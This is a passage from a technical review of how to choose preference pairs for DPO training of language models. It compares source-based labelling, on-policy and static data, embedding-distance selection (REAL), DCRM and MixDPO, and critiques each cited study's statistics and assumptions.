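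One likely reason is that many of the source labels were wrong. A policy that has had safety fine-tuning already refuses some harmful requests, and labelling by source marks those refusals as rejected. Wang and colleagues did not count such cases. They focus instead on how the policy can learn to tell the sources apart without learning anything about safety.

### How a source label teaches source recognition

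The researchers trained a linear classifier to measure how easily chosen and rejected responses could be told apart. When GPT-4o had written all the chosen responses, the classifier scored nearly all of them close to 1 and nearly all the rejected ones close to 0. The scores overlapped much more for self-generated pairs. The DPO loss accordingly dropped almost to zero within a few steps on the GPT-4o pairs but fell slowly on the self-generated ones. Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest at moderate separability. When pairs are very hard to separate, the responses may differ too little in safety, or the labels may be contradictory.

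A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, explains why this happens. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

When the source determines the label, $\pi_w$ is the stronger model's distribution and $\pi_l$ is the policy's. An ideal detector would use their ratio to tell the two models' text apart, and quality affects that ratio only to the extent that it differs between the models. Suppose that 40% of GPT-4o's responses open with a certain phrase and 10% of the policy's do, and that the responses are otherwise alike. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the safety experiments, the formula multiplies the weight of a response with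 that phrase by $4^{10}$, about a million. Training stops far short of this, but it still raises the weight of such responses, whether or not the phrase has anything to do with safety.

In self-generated pairs, the policy's tendencies appear in both $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ and largely cancel. The remaining difference reflects the labeller's preferences, which can still include a judge's bias towards typical text.

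DPO can exaggerate even a small difference between chosen and rejected responses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer responses with three bold headings to responses with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per response to 81.1. When both responses in each pair had three headings, training hardly changed the average (6.1).

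It is still unclear which cue the safety-trained models picked up. Wang and colleagues tried to remove three possible cues from the pairs that combined human-preferred and self-generated responses, which had given an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after cleaning up formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores. Developers therefore can't count on finding the cue and filtering it out.

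Labelling by source can work well outside safety. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, to prefer responses by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those by a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The trained model matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks, although Tülu 3 was trained from the same starting point with stronger response models and GPT-4o's labels. The two Qwen models belong to one family, and neither is the policy. They probably differ less in style than GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter policy do, so quality would account for more of the ratio.

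### When self-generated responses help

The advantage of self-generated pairs in safety training doesn't extend to every policy and task. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared pairs sampled from the current policy with static pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of 17 models. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds, so the labeller cannot explain any difference in results. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

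| Policy | Before | One static round | One on-policy round | Two on-policy rounds | Static, then on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59% | 27.73% | 34.04% | 44.52% | 40.57% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.12% | 20.77% | 13.70% | 19.16% | 33.28% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.81% | 5.97% | 4.21% | 5.55% | 4.92% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.41% | 7.24% | 4.85% | 5.75% | 7.65% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.81% | 1.28% | 1.02% | 2.21% | 2.01% |

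In the first round, on-policy pairs improved Llama-3 three times as much as static pairs did, but improved Zephyr only 0.4 times as much. Zephyr reached a win rate of 33.28% after one static round followed by one on-policy round, compared with 19.16% after two on-policy rounds. The three weakest policies all got slightly worse in their first on-policy round, though differences of a point or two mean little at such low win rates.

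Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the policy has learned little about the labeller's preferences and rarely produces a good response, so it benefits from varied responses by other models. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already produces reasonably good responses and benefits from high-quality ones, which it can now generate itself.

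To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs sampled from Llama-3, which were better than the static pairs but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for static pairs. After a first round on static pairs, the Llama-3 pairs raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more static pairs. This reversal is consistent with the two stages. But Zephyr's own responses raised the win rate by 12.5 points at the later stage, although they were probably no better than Llama-3's, so quality alone does not explain the benefit of on-policy data.

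The paper also proposes a way to tell which stage a policy is in. For each prompt, the labeller compares each of two responses from the policy with each of two from the static dataset. If the policy wins more than half of these comparisons, on-policy pairs should work better. Before training, Llama-3 won 62%, Zephyr 40%, Qwen 35%, Phi-2 23% and Pythia 22%. After a round of training on the static dataset, Zephyr won 66%.

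The test predicted the better kind of data in most cases. One exception was Zephyr, which won 58% of the comparisons after an on-policy round but still gained more from static pairs (8.5 points, against 5.5 from on-policy pairs). The test failed more seriously with SLiC-HF, an alternative to DPO. Llama-3 won 66% of the comparisons after a static round, but an on-policy round then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. Sun and colleagues point out that the result of the test also depends on the dataset and the labeller, so the same policy can be in different stages with different data. In practice the test shows whether the policy already writes better responses than the dataset contains, which is useful to know with or without a theory of stages.

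Label accuracy was not measured, so it's unclear how much labelling errors contributed. A weak policy will often produce two poor responses, as in the GSM8K audit, and the label may then reflect little more than the labeller's taste. Static pairs from many models are more likely to include at least one good response.

### The quality of the chosen response

If weak policies suffer from a lack of good responses, it matters whether both responses in a pair need to be good. Pan and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model, using a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. Pairing the best response as chosen with the worst as rejected gave a length-controlled win rate of 36.5%. They then changed one response at a time. Using the second-best response as rejected lowered the win rate only to 33.6%, while using the second-worst as chosen lowered it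 to 25.8%.

A labelling error that puts a poor response in the chosen position should therefore do more harm than one that only picks the wrong response to reject. However, "quality" here means a high score from a reward model, and the benchmark's judge may share some of that model's preferences. Accuracy on GSM8K varied by only about two points across the same conditions.

Geng and colleagues give less weight to the chosen response. In their experiments, as long as it was not much worse than what the policy could write itself, the gap between the two responses mattered more. Preference training on pairs written entirely by weaker models raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered it to 56.1. This contradicts Pan and colleagues, who suggest that the chosen responses limit how good the trained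 policy can be. The benchmarks may partly explain the disagreement, since Pan and colleagues found their largest effects on open-ended chat, while Geng and colleagues averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding as well.

Self-generated responses can also help when used only as the rejected half of a pair. Pan and colleagues mixed such responses into 10% of the data, and the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. Like the pairs that did badly in safety training, these pairs had another model's response chosen over the policy's own. They may have done no harm here because they were a small part of the data or because the task was different.

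### What the policy does not produce

When both responses come from the policy, the labeller can only rank what the policy has written. If the policy solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, eight independent samples will contain no correct answer 66% of the time, and even a perfect labeller will then have to choose between wrong answers. Taking the best of many samples makes a good response more likely, but it cannot help if the policy never writes one.

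Pan and colleagues state this limit as a theorem: if a good response cannot appear in the data, a step of DPO leaves its probability unchanged. Taken literally, this is too strong for a neural network, which uses the same parameters for all its responses. Training on some responses therefore changes the probability of others, as it did for the model that went from six bold headings to 81. However, the data still contain no direct evidence that the missing response is good.

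Lack of variety is also a problem, because DPO learns from the difference between two responses. If the responses are identical, the push towards one exactly cancels the push away from the other. *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) describes a milder case, in which pairs from a single policy tend to be so alike in style and content that the average margin is close to zero and the gradient is mostly noise.

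The responses in a pair can become more similar with each round. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B by self-rewarding and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs from each round. The score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size, so the model had less to learn from each pair. A smaller gap also makes wrong labels more likely. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that shrinks from 1.8 to 0.2 raises the share of wrong labels from 14% to 45%.

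Their remedy takes responses from different points in training. The rejected response comes from the initial model whenever that model wrote the lowest-scoring one, and the chosen response can come from a temporary model trained one step ahead of the current policy. This gave Llama-3.1-8B a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding. But the label is again partly correlated with which model wrote the response, since older models write more of the rejected responses and newer models write more of the chosen ones. The policy could learn to recognize its own earlier style, although the higher win rate suggests that it learned more than that.

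Responses may lose much of their variety before preference training starts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured response diversity in two models trained from the same base model. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the "Think" version and 38% in the "Instruct" version. DPO then removed more from the Instruct version, which had more left, but it slightly increased diversity on a few math and coding tasks. So DPO does not always narrow the policy's output, and a developer whose samples all look alike may have to change the earlier fine-tuning data.

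Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, found that training can also stall when only the rejected responses come from the policy. They examined SPIN, a method that always treats a human-annotated answer as chosen and the policy's answer as rejected. After the first round on Zephyr-7B, the responses from successive rounds had nearly the same distribution of log-probabilities, and average benchmark accuracy stayed around 58.6%. The source labels were also often wrong. GPT-4o-mini rated about 30% of the policy's answers as equal to or better than the human one. In one case the human-annotated answer refused to write a clothing review, and the policy wrote a detailed one. (Ties are not clear errors, so the true error rate is somewhat below 30%.)

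Yang and colleagues attribute the stalling to a large initial margin between human and generated text, which leaves little loss to train on. This does not quite fit their formula, because the margin in the loss starts each round at zero for every pair, when the reference model is the policy itself. The policy may instead learn to tell human text from its own within a few steps, which would bring the loss close to zero, as happened with the GPT-4o pairs in safety training.

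In the revised method, GPT-4o-mini decided which answer was better, and the training added learned noise to the reference model's output for the rejected response, which shrinks the margin and keeps the gradient from fading. Zephyr's average accuracy rose from 58.7% to 61.2% over the full run. Each change helped separately, and correcting the labels helped most in the round where the policy's answers most often beat the human ones. The improvement depended on labels from a stronger outside model, so it does not show that a policy can escape stagnation by itself.

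## Choosing unlike responses, or similar responses of unequal quality

Researchers give opposite advice on which two responses to pair when the policy has written several to the same prompt. Some recommend pairing the least similar responses, because a labeller makes fewer mistakes when the difference is obvious. Others recommend pairing responses that differ only in quality, because DPO also teaches the policy any irrelevant feature that separates chosen from rejected responses.

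### Selecting pairs by their embeddings

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *REAL*, argue for unlike responses. Their method picks a pair before anybody has labelled it, so it needs no quality scores, and a person then labels only that pair. It compares responses by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar numbers for texts of similar content. The embedding of a response is the average of the language model's last internal state $h_l$ over the $L$ tokens of the response, and the similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

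$$v(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_l(y), \qquad \cos(y_1,y_2) = \frac{v(y_1)\cdot v(y_2)}{\lVert v(y_1)\rVert\,\lVert v(y_2)\rVert}$$

From the responses to one prompt, the researchers form four kinds of pair:

- **Hard:** the two responses with the highest cosine similarity.
- **Easy:** the two with the lowest.
- **Centroid:** an algorithm (K-means) splits the responses into two clusters, and the pair consists of the response nearest the centre of each cluster.
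- **Random:** any two.

"Easy" and "hard" describe how far apart the two responses' embeddings are, with easy pairs further apart. The hypothesis is that people also find easy pairs easier to judge. Zhang and colleagues expected a trade-off, since similar responses might teach finer distinctions but are also easier to mislabel. Choosing easy pairs therefore assumes that the labeller's errors are mostly random and occur mostly on similar responses.

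The model embeds each response without its prompt. In a check on 20 pairs at six points during DPO training, the similarity between the two responses' embeddings hardly changed, so a developer can select all the pairs once before training. This saves little work in the full loop, because the policy writes new responses every round. Without the prompt, the embeddings also can't show whether a response does what the user asked. The two replies about moving an appointment in the first section differ almost only in the time, so the pair would probably count as hard even though its label is clear.

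### Results on Reddit comments

SHP2 is a dataset of Reddit posts with several comments each. In each pair of comments, the one with the better vote score is the chosen response. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on SHP2 with DPO, once for each kind of pair. The table gives the policy's average reward margin on test pairs.

| Policy | Centroid | Easy | Random | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
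| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.54 | 2.33 | 2.23 | 1.88 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.65 | 3.28 | 3.18 | 2.85 |

Easy pairs did only 3% to 4% better than random pairs, while hard pairs did 10% to 34% worse. So avoiding the most similar responses seems to matter more than finding the least similar ones.

The good result for centroid pairs supports this reading. Most prompts had three responses, and splitting three responses into two clusters normally groups the two most similar ones and leaves the third by itself. The two grouped responses are equally near their cluster's centre, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The centroid pair is then the third response plus either of the other two, so it is never the hard pair. If ties are broken at random, it is the easy pair half the time and the pair of intermediate similarity the other half.

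A rough calculation suggests that the middling pairs were the best. If training on a mixture of pairs gives the average of their separate margins, then for Llama-2 the result for random pairs implies a margin of 3.41 for middling pairs, and the result for centroid pairs implies 4.02. The two estimates differ, so the averaging assumption is crude or the results are noisy, but both exceed the 3.28 for easy pairs. Both estimates also exceed the margin for easy pairs with Phi-1.5 and Pythia. If this is right, the least similar responses do not make the best pairs.

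Margins measure success only indirectly, because a policy's margin can be larger either because it ranks more pairs correctly or because its probabilities have moved further from the reference model's. Zhang and colleagues observed that training on easy pairs left both the chosen and the rejected responses with lower implicit rewards than training on hard pairs did. Easy pairs therefore produced larger margins by lowering the rewards of the rejected responses more, not by making the chosen responses more probable.

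The researchers also weakened the test when they cleaned the data, by dropping every pair in which the chosen comment's score was less than 1.5 times the rejected one's. This filter probably removed many of the mislabelled pairs that the method is meant to avoid, so easy pairs might have had a larger advantage without it. The filter relies on votes, which a developer choosing pairs before labelling would not have.

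In a more direct test, GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses to 100 prompts with those of the model before DPO. Centroid pairs gave the highest win rate. The paper's text reports the highest loss rate for easy pairs, but this may be an error because it contradicts the paper's conclusion that both kinds of pair make the model more helpful.

### Results on Anthropic's dialogue data

HH-RLHF has only one pair of responses per prompt, so the researchers could not choose between pairs for the same prompt. Instead, they sorted all the pairs in the dataset by how similar their two responses were. They called the more similar half hard and the less similar half easy, and drew a random half for comparison. GPT-4 then judged the trained models against their starting versions on 100 prompts. The table gives the win rates.

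| Policy | Task | Easy | Random | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | harmlessness | 55% | 54% | 53% |
| Pythia-2.8B | harmlessness | 69% | 64% | 65% |
| Llama-2-7B | harmlessness | 72% | 67% | 66% |
| Phi-1.5 | helpfulness | 76% | 71% | 72% |
| Pythia-2.8B | helpfulness | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Llama-2-7B | helpfulness | 80% | 76% | 78% |

Zhang and colleagues understate their 90% margin of error by a factor of ten. They give it as 0.0074, less than one percentage point, which would make nearly all of these differences significant. But they report standard errors between 0.042 and 0.045, and a 90% margin is 1.645 times the standard error, which gives about 0.07, or seven percentage points. Easy pairs lead random ones by one to five points, so every lead falls within the margin of a single win rate. The margin for a difference between two win rates is wider, around ten points if the two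 sets of judgements are independent.

All six leads are in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect. They average 3.5 points, with a 90% margin of about 4.4 points, again assuming independence. The claim that hard pairs hurt has less support here, since hard pairs did better than random pairs in three of the six comparisons and were only half a point worse on average.

The paper's claim that the method saves 28% to 65% of the labelling work is based on reward margins on HH-RLHF, where training on easy pairs reached the random baseline's margin with that much less data. This does not show that a developer could collect 65% fewer labels and get equally good responses. The estimate is also coarse for the two smaller models, because the researchers measured their margins only once every 3,000 examples, about a seventh of the training set.

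Sorting the dataset by similarity also puts different prompts in the easy and hard halves. A request for something dangerous might get two very different responses, a refusal and a compliant answer, while small talk might get two similar replies. Part of the advantage of easy pairs could therefore come from training on more useful prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to SHP2, where every kind of pair comes from the same prompts, but the advantage over random pairs there was very small.

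In a separate experiment on existing datasets, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) also found little benefit from using dissimilar pairs to train larger models. It compared reward models trained on pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8 with those trained on random samples of the same size. The choice of pairs made little difference for models with 1 billion parameters or more, but the dissimilar pairs often gave better accuracy at 350 million.

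Another result in the paper may explain why. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels at random, most of the reward models kept over 90% of their accuracy. If random errors do so little harm, removing some of them by careful selection cannot help much. (These were reward models and not policies trained with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter base model also lost about a fifth of its accuracy on HH-RLHF.)

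### Disagreement with GPT-4

To explain the advantage of easy pairs, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel 200 pairs from each subset. GPT-4's labels matched the original ones most often on easy pairs and least often on hard ones. The researchers conclude that the hard subset contains more labelling errors.

That is probably true, but GPT-4 also makes more mistakes when two responses are close. Suppose that GPT-4 and the annotators both follow the Bradley-Terry model and err independently. With a quality gap of 2, each is wrong 12% of the time and they agree on 79% of pairs. With a gap of 0.5, each is wrong 38% of the time and they agree on 53%. In both cases, the original label is correct in half of the disagreements.

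A shared bias is more misleading, because it can raise agreement while making the labels worse. Suppose the gap is 0.5, the worse response is longer, and both GPT-4 and the annotators favour longer responses as strongly as the biased labeller in the first section. Their agreement rises from 53% to 61%, while the share of wrong labels rises from 38% to 73%. Unlike responses are more likely to differ in length, so higher agreement on easy pairs may partly reflect a shared preference for longer responses. People could have settled this question by examining the same 200 pairs closely.

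### Distance and quality are different things

The case for easy pairs depends on the assumption that responses with distant embeddings also differ more in quality, which the experiments on SHP2 and HH-RLHF did not test. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a negative correlation in UltraFeedback between the embedding distance of two responses and the gap between the ratings that a language model had given them.

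The paper calls this counter-intuitive and suggests that the embedding model may be at fault. A simpler explanation, which the paper's own examples illustrate, is that similar responses can differ greatly in quality. One prompt asks how many chloroplasts hyenas have. The chosen response, rated 10, says that animals have none, and the rejected one, rated 2, says that hyenas have around 100. Both are about hyenas and chloroplasts, so their embeddings may well be close, although only the first is correct. Conversely, two good answers to an open-ended request can have almost nothing in common.

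Whether distance helps may therefore depend on the data. In HH-RLHF, unlike responses may often be a refusal and a compliant answer, a difference that a labeller can easily judge. In UltraFeedback, they may mostly be responses from two models with different styles. Samples from one policy share a style, so neither dataset is a good guide to self-generated pairs.

SHP2's responses are comments by Reddit users and HH-RLHF's come from Anthropic's models, so the policy did not write the responses it trained on in any of these experiments. A search found no test of embedding distance on self-generated pairs. The closest work is *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026), which samples a pool of responses from the policy before preference training and then selects pairs to label. It selects the pairs whose labels would improve the trained policy most for a given budget,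 rather than simply choosing distant responses.

In their simplest case, each response has an embedding $\phi(x,y)$ and the policy's preference depends linearly on it. How strongly one comparison bears on the policy's parameters is then $\beta$ times the difference between the two embeddings. In a logistic model such as Bradley-Terry, the information in a label is

$$I = p(1-p)\,g\,g^{\top}, \qquad g = \beta\,\big[\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big]$$

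where $p$ is the probability that the labeller prefers $y_1$. A larger difference between the embeddings gives more information, which favours unlike responses. But the factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the labeller is equally likely to choose either one. It is 0.25 for a tie and 0.105 for a quality gap of 2. For the same embedding difference, a label on a tied pair is therefore about 2.4 times as informative, even though it is as unreliable as a label can be.

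If one response is obviously better, the label mostly confirms what the model could already predict. The most informative pairs therefore have distant embeddings but similar quality, and someone trying to avoid labelling errors would leave them out. The direction of the difference also matters. A hundred pairs that all contrast a formal answer with a casual one provide a lot of information about formality and little about anything else. The cosine similarity within each pair doesn't show whether the pairs all differ in the same way.

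Han and colleagues report that, in experiments on film reviews and HH-RLHF, their designs needed fewer labels than common selection rules. Their theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with no bias, so errors on close pairs average out. If the labeller favours long answers, an efficient design will only make the trained model learn that preference sooner.

### Reward margin per unit of distance

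Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, recommend pairs of similar responses in which one is clearly better. An early experiment shows the problem they wanted to avoid. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to prefer the responses of Gemma-2-9B-IT to those of Mistral-7B. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most in the trained model's answers, five were parts of emoji, and most of the others were also stylistic, such as asterisks for bold text. The model's raw win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%.

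Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, divides the difference that training should teach by the total difference between the responses:

$$\text{DCRM}(y^+,y^-) = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward-model score minus the rejected one's. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The reward margins in these experiments average only a few hundredths of a point, and for margins that small the numerator is almost exactly a quarter of the margin. Edit distance makes up most of the denominator, so DCRM is roughly proportional to the reward gained per token changed.

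The pairing method runs as follows.

1. The policy writes five responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model, ArmoRM, scores each one.
3. The algorithm computes DCRM for every possible pair.
4. The pair with the highest value goes into training, with the higher-scoring response as chosen.

Suppose one pair has a reward margin of 0.04 and a distance of 500, and another has a margin of 0.03 and a distance of 300. The usual method takes the responses with the highest and lowest scores, so it would select the first pair. DCRM selects the second because it has a larger reward margin per edit. DCRM needs no extra samples or reward scores, and calculating the distances takes little compute.

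Huang and Goyal applied both methods to the same self-generated responses to 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. The last two columns show how DCRM's pairs differed, on average, from the pairs with the largest reward margin.

| Policy | Before | Largest reward margin | Highest DCRM | Edit distance | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 12.57% | 22.36% | 22.41% | −13% | −11% |
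| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 14.15% | 22.80% | 24.77% | −18% | −15% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 16.07% | 27.03% | 28.08% | −14% | −10% |

DCRM improved the results by 0.1 to 2.0 points, while training on the ordinary pairs improved them by 9 to 11 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a raw win rate of 25% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and none of DCRM's improvements clearly exceeds chance. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, DCRM was better for two of the policies and slightly worse for Llama-2. DCRM's effect is probably positive but small.

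Self-generated pairs already contain few irrelevant differences, which may explain the small effect, as Huang and Goyal suggest for Llama-2. When all five responses came from Mistral-7B instead of the policy, DCRM raised the win rates by 1.9 to 3.8 points.

The ablations on Llama-2 show that the reward margin contributes most to performance. Choosing the pair with the smallest combined distance, without regard to reward, gave a length-controlled win rate of only 14.81%, since nearly identical responses leave the model little to learn. Removing the edit distance while keeping the other two terms raised the win rate to 24.04% but lowered the Arena-Hard score by 1.5 points. It is therefore unclear how much the edit distance, the largest part of the denominator, contributes.

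Across the paper's datasets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement from training, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. But the datasets also differ in the source of their responses. Self-generated pairs tend to have both high DCRM and good results, and they could do well for other reasons, such as being on-policy.

Huang and Goyal also tried to check whether DCRM's pairs contain a larger share of useful differences. They used GPT-4o-mini to identify the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs, and which response was better on each. After reselection, the share of differences that were relevant and favoured the chosen response went from 41.8% to 41.5% for Llama-2's self-generated pairs, and from 43.3% to 44.8% for Llama-3.2's. Changes this small could be due to chance. Huang and Goyal did not measure how many labels were wrong.

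### What a biased reward model does to each rule

The lack of label checks matters because a bias in ArmoRM's scores can affect both the choice of pair and its label. DCRM may help here in a way that the paper does not discuss. Suppose the reward model favours some feature, and the bonus grows in proportion to the distance $d$ between the responses. If the response with more of that feature has a true quality advantage of $q$ (negative if it is worse), then

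$$r_\Delta = q + c\,d, \qquad \frac{r_\Delta}{d} = \frac{q}{d} + c$$

Selecting pairs by the largest margin favours distant responses, because distance itself adds to the score. Dividing the margin by the distance makes the bias the same constant for every such pair, so it no longer affects which of them ranks highest. The label may still be wrong, since the bias remains in the score, but the selection no longer favours the pairs that the bias distorts most.

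Some features take very few tokens to add. In the tests by Fein and colleagues described earlier, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer was enough to make reward models misjudge many pairs. Two responses that differ only in such a phrase have a tiny distance between them and a large reward margin, so they will rank highly under DCRM.

The next table illustrates both cases with invented numbers. For each pair, "quality" is the true quality of the response that the reward model scores higher minus the true quality of the other, so a negative value means the label is wrong.

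| Pair | Quality | Bias | Reward margin | Distance | Margin per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| similar responses, one better | +1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| very different responses | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5 | 0.4 |
| same response with one phrase added | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

If the pool contains only the similar pair and the very different pair, DCRM's ratio selects the similar pair, which is labelled correctly. Selecting by the largest reward margin or the greatest distance picks the other pair, which is mislabelled. If the pool also contains the pair with the added phrase, the ratio selects that one, and its label is wrong. DCRM therefore relies on the assumption that the reward model's mistakes grow with the distance between responses. That seems reasonable for a bias toward length or elaborate layout, but less so for a bias toward flattery or confidence. Other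 methods select pairs by reward alone. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compares 21 such pairings.

### Training on nearly tied pairs

Many developers discard pairs with a small reward margin because their labels are less reliable. Pang and colleagues found that DPO learns less from these pairs. When they trained Llama-3-8B on three subsets of UltraFeedback with 5,000 pairs each, the results got worse as the gap between the two ratings shrank. They argue that the DPO loss causes this, and that the same pairs are useful if the policy is trained only to imitate the chosen response.

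Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the largest rating gap to the smallest. It trains on most of them with DPO and then switches to supervised fine-tuning for those with a gap below a threshold $\tau$:

$$L = \begin{cases} L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l) & \text{if } s_w - s_l \ge \tau \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}) & \text{if } s_w - s_l < \tau \end{cases}$$

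Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the chosen one. The second loss does not include the rejected response. A wrong label on a close pair therefore hardly matters, because the policy only imitates a response that is nearly as good as the alternative.

The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for Llama-3-8B after several versions of the training, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

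| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| before preference training | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| MixDPO, fine-tuning on 7,387 pairs ($\tau=0.5$) | 14.42% | 36.65% |
| MixDPO, fine-tuning on 18,653 pairs ($\tau=1$) | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| MixDPO, fine-tuning on 30,653 pairs ($\tau=1.5$) | 3.80% | 2.61% |
| MixDPO with two groups of pairs swapped | 8.72% | 30.31% |

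MixDPO's improvement over DPO is large but does not extend to Arena-Hard, where it scored 16.6% against DPO's 20.4%. Much of the rise in raw win rate may come from training on easy pairs before difficult ones rather than from the close pairs, because SelectiveDPO, an earlier method that uses the same order but discards difficult pairs, reached a raw win rate of 30.43%. Its length-controlled win rate was only 8.85%. Pang and colleagues note that the fine-tuning stage counteracts the tendency towards long responses, which would help most on the length-controlled measure.

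The paper describes the threshold of 0.5 as the smallest gap between ratings, which suggests that the pairs below it are exact ties. The two ratings are identical in all five of its printed examples of close pairs. If the pairs below the threshold are all ties, they contain no preference, and which response counts as chosen is arbitrary. The experiment would then show that a tied response can be worth imitating, but not that a doubtful label carries information. The results got much worse once the fine-tuning stage included pairs whose ratings differed.

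Pang and colleagues also test the effect of noisy ratings. They swap the tenth of the data with the smallest gaps and the tenth just above it, so the wrong group gets the fine-tuning. The length-controlled win rate falls from 14.42% to 8.72%, slightly below plain DPO. They present this as evidence of robustness because the result remains comparable to other methods. It could equally show that MixDPO depends on identifying the ties correctly, since a modest sorting mistake removed its whole advantage on that measure. The swap changes which loss each pair gets but leaves every preference label unchanged, so the test does not measure the effect of wrong labels.

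Sorting by embedding distance instead of the rating gap gave 8.75%, again no better than plain DPO. This is weak evidence against embedding distance, because those runs used one tenth of the main experiment's learning rate.

MixDPO relies on the assumptions that the labeller can recognize a tie, that its labels are right when it sees a clear difference, and that tied responses are good enough to imitate. The last assumption fails in cases like the GSM8K audit, where most pairs consisted of two wrong answers. Pang and colleagues compared tied pairs of high and low quality and found little difference, but they trained on those pairs with DPO, which does not train the model to imitate either response.

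The benefit may also disappear when the policy wrote both responses. UltraFeedback's come from other models, so imitating them can teach the policy something new. If the label on a tied pair is arbitrary, the chosen response is roughly a random sample from the policy, and the average effect of imitating one's own random samples is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = 0$$

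Fine-tuning on a response sampled from the policy makes that response more probable, but over many samples these effects cancel out. Dividing the loss by the number of tokens, as MixDPO does, leaves a slight bias towards shorter responses. In practice the fine-tuning comes after DPO, so the samples would come from the pre-DPO policy, and imitating them would partly undo DPO. This might limit drift, much as replay does in DICE, but it would not add information about which responses are better.

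## Taking the best and worst of many samples

CREAM and DICE both use the max-min rule, which pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. The rule is simpler than DCRM or MixDPO, and developers still use it. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current version in which a separate language model scored four responses to each prompt. To limit length bias, the developers dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

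*Finding the Sweet Spot* tested up to 400 responses per prompt, and the extra samples did not help, even though more samples should widen the quality gap between the best and worst responses and make the label easier to get right.

### Max-min pairs with up to 400 samples

The researchers trained four policies with DPO, two based on Llama-3-8B and two on Mistral-7B. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started at 23.75%.

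| Samples per prompt | Win rate with max-min pairs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 31.86% |
| 5 | 45.23% |
| 20 | 46.88% |
| 60 | 42.98% |
| 200 | 43.11% |
| 400 | 42.01% |

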